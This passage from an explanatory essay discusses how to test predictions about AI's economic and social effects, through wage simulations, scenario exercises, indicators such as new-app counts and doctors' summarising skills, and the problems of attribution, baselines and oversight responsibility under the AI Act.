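*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) is one such stress test, for rapid AI adoption. Its simulated firms choose between AI and a worker for each task. They take wages as given, so no firm accounts for how its choice affects everyone's income. The maximum share of tasks that AI can take over is somewhere between 40% and 80%. Because this range is so wide, the simulation is better suited to finding out which assumptions lead to trouble than to predicting when trouble will come.

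In the simulations in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. Wages can rise indefinitely if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if AI eventually performs every task. They can start falling before that point if automation outpaces investment.

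Wages can either rise or fall in the model, so neither outcome alone could refute it. To test it, a modeller would have to publish in advance the assumed pace of automation and investment and the wages they imply. If automation and investment then followed the assumed path but wages differed from the prediction, the model would be wrong.

### Scenario exercises

In a scenario exercise, analysts take several possible futures, without necessarily estimating how likely each is, and consider what would happen in each. Bengio and colleagues drew on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe where AI may stand in 2030. They consider three paths plausible: progress slows or stops, continues at recent rates, or accelerates dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research.

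The hospital could check its plans against these paths. If progress stops, it can keep one version of the letter assistant for years and test it thoroughly. If progress continues, a trial using two months of letters still gives useful results for each major update. If progress accelerates, the version in the trial may be obsolete before the pharmacists finish checking, so the hospital would depend more on safeguards that work with any version, such as the comparison with the prescribing record. The main practical benefit of the exercise is finding measures like this one, which are worth having in all three cases.

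Together, "slower", "the same" and "faster" cover every possible speed, so events can't prove the set wrong. The set could still leave out something important, such as the possibility that models might improve quickly while governments or developers restrict access to them. Scenarios with dates are easier to check. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes events in order over the following few years, so readers can compare it with what happened. A missed date would count against the scenario's timing, but its account of why one event leads to another could still be right.

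### Indicators watched over time

An indicator is a quantity that researchers measure repeatedly to detect a change they can't observe directly. Demirer and colleagues built one for software by counting the new applications each month in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications has increased broadly since mid-2025, sharply at Apple but hardly at all at SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new applications did not attract even a modest audience.

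This may be because the extra applications are poor or because people need more time to discover them. If discovery is the problem, applications from 2025 should eventually gain more users than earlier ones had at the same age. If they don't, poor quality becomes the more likely explanation.

Indicators of social harm are harder to choose. To find out whether junior doctors are losing their ability to summarise, the hospital could ask each year's intake to write five letters unaided and have senior doctors mark them without knowing the year. It would need results from before it introduced the assistant. It would also have to decide in advance how far marks must fall before it changes its training, or managers could explain away each small decline.

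### Attribution, baselines and responsibility

Even a good indicator shows only that something changed. If marks fall, the cause could be the assistant, a change in medical schools or a busier ward. Researchers usually look for the cause by comparing people who use AI with people who don't, but this method can fail when AI affects both groups.

Suppose AI eliminates 3 of every 100 jobs in one occupation, and those workers all find jobs in a second occupation of the same size (these figures are also invented). The first occupation shrinks by 3% and the second grows by 3%, so comparing them shows a gap of 6 percentage points, although total employment has not changed. Comparisons can also miss real effects. If chatbots lowered pay equally for everyone in an occupation, comparing users with non-users would show no effect.

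As AI spreads, researchers lose the AI-free baseline they need to measure its effects. Demirer and colleagues worried that developers who seemed not to use AI were using it privately, so they compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. This avoids the problem of hidden AI use, but anything else that changed during the year can distort the result. Researchers who start in 2030 may not find a recent year without AI to compare with, so statistical offices would need to collect the relevant data now, before anyone knows which effects will matter.

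The last difficulty is that nobody is responsible for acting on the results. A developer is responsible for its model and a hospital for its letters. Terren points out that monitoring under the AI Act falls mainly to providers and concentrates on technical compliance and serious incidents, not on long-term effects on society. This monitoring could therefore miss a slow loss of skill across a profession.

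Finance is a partial precedent. After the 2008 crisis, the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch the financial system as a whole. The board can issue warnings and recommendations but can't force a bank to change. A similar body for AI would have a harder task, because banks must report their largest loans and other exposures to supervisors, while hospitals, banks and courts have no comparable duty to report which general-purpose model they depend on.
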